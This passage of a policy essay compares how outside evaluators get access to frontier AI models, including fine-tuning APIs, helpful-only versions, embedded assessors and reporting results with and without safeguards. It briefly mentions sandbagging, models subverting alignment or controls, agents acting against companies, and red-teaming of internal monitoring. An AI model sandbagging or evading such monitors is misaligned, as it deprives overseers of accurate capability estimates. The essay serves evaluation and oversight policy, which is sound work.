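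The basis for giving evaluators fine-tuning access is weaker. The code calls for evaluators to assess safeguards under adversarial pressure, and Charnock and colleagues infer that this may require fine-tuning the model. They also cite the AI Evaluator Forum, which recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when users have it. That recommendation covers Gemini 3.8 Flash but not GPT-6, which no customer can fine-tune. A developer that closes its fine-tuning service therefore also removes one of the better arguments for giving evaluators this access.

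The code gives its clearest guidance on time, treating 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. A fine-tuning customer can spend months on a model if the service stays open.

### Why the UK institute wanted both

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, asked for a helpful-only model, the version the company will release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and access to a fine-tuning API. Its reason for all four is that evaluators have to draw out a model's full capabilities, as far as possible, to judge both the potential risk and whether the existing safeguards are enough.

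A helpful-only model and a fine-tuning API help evaluators with different problems. The helpful-only model deals with refusals. The institute describes fine-tuning as additional training for particular tasks, for instance on questions and answers in the field under evaluation. Its later auditing game showed that an evaluator who has only a helpful-only model can miss abilities that this kind of training would bring out.

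Fine-tuning can also make a score too high. To guard against this, the institute keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation separate from those in the final test. It also lists the launch of a fine-tuning API among the changes that could justify retesting a released system, because customers may then be able to bring out abilities they couldn't before.

The institute also wanted companies to promise not to log its questions, so that they wouldn't learn its tests. A developer that kept the questions could train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident. A paying customer can seldom make this request either.

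### What OpenAI gave evaluators in 2025

Some evaluators got models without the usual refusals. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to test their own biological scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The aim was to learn whether the model could bring a motivated novice materially closer to carrying out the work.

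Having experts question a tuned model comes closer to the real concern than a multiple-choice score does. An outside tester could hire experts to do this, but only with an older or smaller model, and only after release.

Organisations that tested GPT-5 for biological and hacking risks used versions with and without safety mitigations. Some evaluators could read the model's raw reasoning, which can reveal sandbagging. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed to retain none of the evaluators' data. These arrangements were exceptions to OpenAI's default of providing models that are public or ready for release.

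OpenAI had outsiders review its fine-tuning of gpt-oss instead of having them repeat it, saying that experiments on this scale need infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the major AI companies. That is a fair point about the reinforcement learning. But the gain in biology came mostly from removing refusals and adding a browser, and independent evaluators could probably have reproduced much of it on a modest budget.

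### Evaluators inside the companies

The main development in 2026 was that companies brought evaluators inside. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR was assessing whether the AI agents that the companies use internally might act against the companies' wishes.

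Anthropic went further in the autumn. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six-member team publishes. However, Anthropic can require redactions, and it used that right heavily in the first month.

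METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. But METR says much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement where they would most want to use their own.

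OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on Apollo's work.

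Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, read the models' raw reasoning, and review some of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff members and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

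Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme for embedding them falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Many safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

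Outside testers want to know what a malicious user could get from a model without refusals, but even generous access of this kind is mostly for studying other things. The embedded teams at OpenAI are studying how the models behave and how well the company checks them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a policy paper that Charnock also worked on, recommends starting with three areas, none of which requires testing a helpful-only model on virology: monitoring of AI agents inside the company, security controls on those agents, and model alignment.

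Anthropic's other partnerships may fill some of the gap. The company is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists model evaluation and safeguard testing among the tasks of Accenture, a consulting firm.

### Where fine-tuning appears in these arrangements

Fine-tuning access has been rare, and the clearest cases involve OpenAI. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 in 2023 as part of a project with the company. Apollo Research also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning API for weaknesses before its release, but the aim was to secure the service rather than to measure what a model knows.

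The only fine-tuning that OpenAI describes in its 2025 account of its work with evaluators is its own, on gpt-oss. Transluce's published terms mention neither fine-tuning nor a helpful-only model, though they allow Transluce to run some of its own tools and evaluations. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic might include fine-tuning a model, depending on what METR's staff may do with the internal tools.

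An evaluator whose request to fine-tune a model was turned down might not have been free to say so, because the terms of the agreement are confidential in the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025. The newer arrangements allow more disclosure. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and it has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so the public should learn the outcome of any request to fine-tune.

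### The routes compared

The comparison below describes each kind of access separately, as developers have offered it or as Charnock and colleagues propose it. An evaluator might have several kinds at once.

| | Fine-tuning API | Helpful-only model, filters off | Unscreened fine-tuning | Work inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After release, often by months | Possible before release | Possible before release | Possible during training and internal use |
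| Same model as the public uses? | A tuned copy, usually of an older or smaller model | A separate version of the same model | A tuned copy of the same model | Whichever models the company agrees to share, including unreleased ones |
| Refusals | Some may remain | Few, if the developer made the version well | The evaluator can train them away | Depends on the terms |
| Filters | The provider decides | Off | Off for training data; other filters depend on the terms | Depends on the terms |
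| Control over training | The tester's data, if it passes screening, and a few settings | None | Any data; at AL3, the training formula too | Often none |
| Cost | About $50 to $120 per job in published studies, plus the testing | Mostly staff time; the developer may pay | Staff time and computing; the developer may pay | Weeks or months of work by both sides |
| Freedom to publish | No prior approval, but the account may be at risk | Often needs the developer's approval | Likely to need the developer's approval | The company can redact, and may bar some results |
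| Can others repeat it? | Yes, while the service and the model last | Only with the same access | Only with the same access | Rarely |

The fine-tuning API does worst on the rows that determine how accurate the score is and best on the rows about publication and repetition. The difference in price matters less than it seems, because outside testers and evaluators who get a helpful-only model for free both have to pay experts to write questions and grade answers.

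Publication can be less restricted than the table might suggest. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts lets researchers use results from publicly released models in noncommercial publications. Findings about unreleased models need written approval. A helpful-only version would presumably need that approval too, since the public never gets it.

### The case for testers whom nobody chose

A developer that grants access chooses who evaluates its models. Suppose a company has invited two evaluators, and one keeps reporting higher scores for dangerous abilities because it works harder at elicitation. The company could invite only the other one next time, citing cost or scheduling, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the scores were the reason. The published results could then be too reassuring even if both evaluators were honest.

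OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that payment never depends on the results, but a firm that wants a second contract may still hesitate to report an unwelcome finding. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

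A paying customer doesn't need an invitation, so a university group the company has never heard of can run the test. If the group gets a surprising result, a critic can buy the same fine-tuning job and check it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation. Charnock and colleagues say that stable access to the same model helps prevent developers from publishing only their most favourable results.

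The independence has limits, though. OpenAI ended most outside testing of this kind on its models when it stopped selling fine-tuning, and it didn't have to forbid anyone's research to do so.

### The developers' case

Developers can reply that granted access produces a better measurement at much lower risk. The evaluator gets the model the developer is considering releasing, early enough for the result to change that decision. A dozen vetted organisations can have this access without the company offering thousands of customers a fine-tuning service that might remove the model's refusals.

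This is the strongest argument against relying on fine-tuning APIs, but it also supports giving vetted evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues consider the possibility that an evaluator might use a helpful-only model for crime, such as planning a cyberattack. That risk seems small when staff are named, accounts are temporary and every request is recorded, and developers already accept it for some evaluators.

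Leaks are a more serious concern. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model may have training data and methods that would help an attacker. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. People who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge between them, and METR now has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But most of these risks apply to unreleased models and internal documents. If an evaluator fine-tunes a released model through an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers.

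Granting access also takes time from people preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues note that long evaluations can delay a launch, and that the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the released version. This is presumably harder for smaller developers than for OpenAI or Google.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a newly discovered way around a safeguard, because publishing it at once would help attackers. But reporting only a capability score, such as that a model answers 70% of hard virology questions correctly when it doesn't refuse, gives an attacker no method, and there may be nothing to fix quickly.

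Developers can also point to risks that a fine-tuning customer cannot study. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst of these risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and depend on the company's own monitoring. In 2026, for example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which nobody could have discovered by fine-tuning a released model.

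The two sides disagree mainly about who should control the access, and less about how deep it should be. A government body such as the UK institute is one compromise, because it can protect secrets and doesn't depend on a developer for funding. But it still needs the developer's cooperation, and its findings may reach the public late or in summary. An independent panel that chose the evaluators and paid them from a common fund would stop developers from picking their own testers, but other researchers still couldn't repeat the work.

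### Publishing results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues propose that companies test each model both with and without safeguards and report both results, which wouldn't give outsiders any new access. Companies would have to disclose the results to approved government bodies, use standard test methods, and give the public a minimum level of detail. If full publication would be dangerous, a company could tell the public only whether the model had crossed a set threshold, and give the government the methods and figures to check.

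A review of company practice in early 2025 found that few reports came close to giving detailed results for models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did best, with detailed results for versions of its o1 model before and after safety training. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused, and gave no results for the finished product. Meta described one set of tests as "without guardrails", although the models in them kept refusing. Google reported only on the safeguarded versions of Gemini 1.5. It was also selling fine-tuning for that model, so outside testers might have been able to measure what it could do without safeguards, which Google hadn't published.

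The proposal would meet a large part of the need. Suppose a company reported that its newest model correctly answered 70% of a set of hard biology questions without safeguards and 2% with them. Outsiders would then know roughly how much capability the refusals were hiding in the model they care about, without anyone having to fine-tune it to stop refusing. Policymakers would also know how much depended on the safeguards working.

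But a published figure depends on how well the company elicited the model's abilities. A company that used poor prompts or gave the model no tools could honestly report 40% for a model capable of 70%. Meta's example shows that a label such as "without guardrails" isn't enough either, so the company should publish the remaining refusal rate alongside the score. Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold hides how close it came. Government checks would help with all of these problems, but the public would still have to trust the government.

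An outside tester with a fine-tuning API could provide another check on a company's reported results, mostly by showing when they are too low. If a company reports a score of 45% for a helpful-only model, and the tester gets 60% on the same questions after training on unrelated data, the company's figure was probably too low. A score of 35% wouldn't cast much doubt on the company's figure, because a customer's fine-tuning job tends to underestimate what the model can do.

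To check a company's published figures, a tester would need a version of the model that customers can tune, and either the company's questions or a public test that the company also used. If Google published such figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, outsiders could try to check them now. For GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, they would first need the developer's permission.
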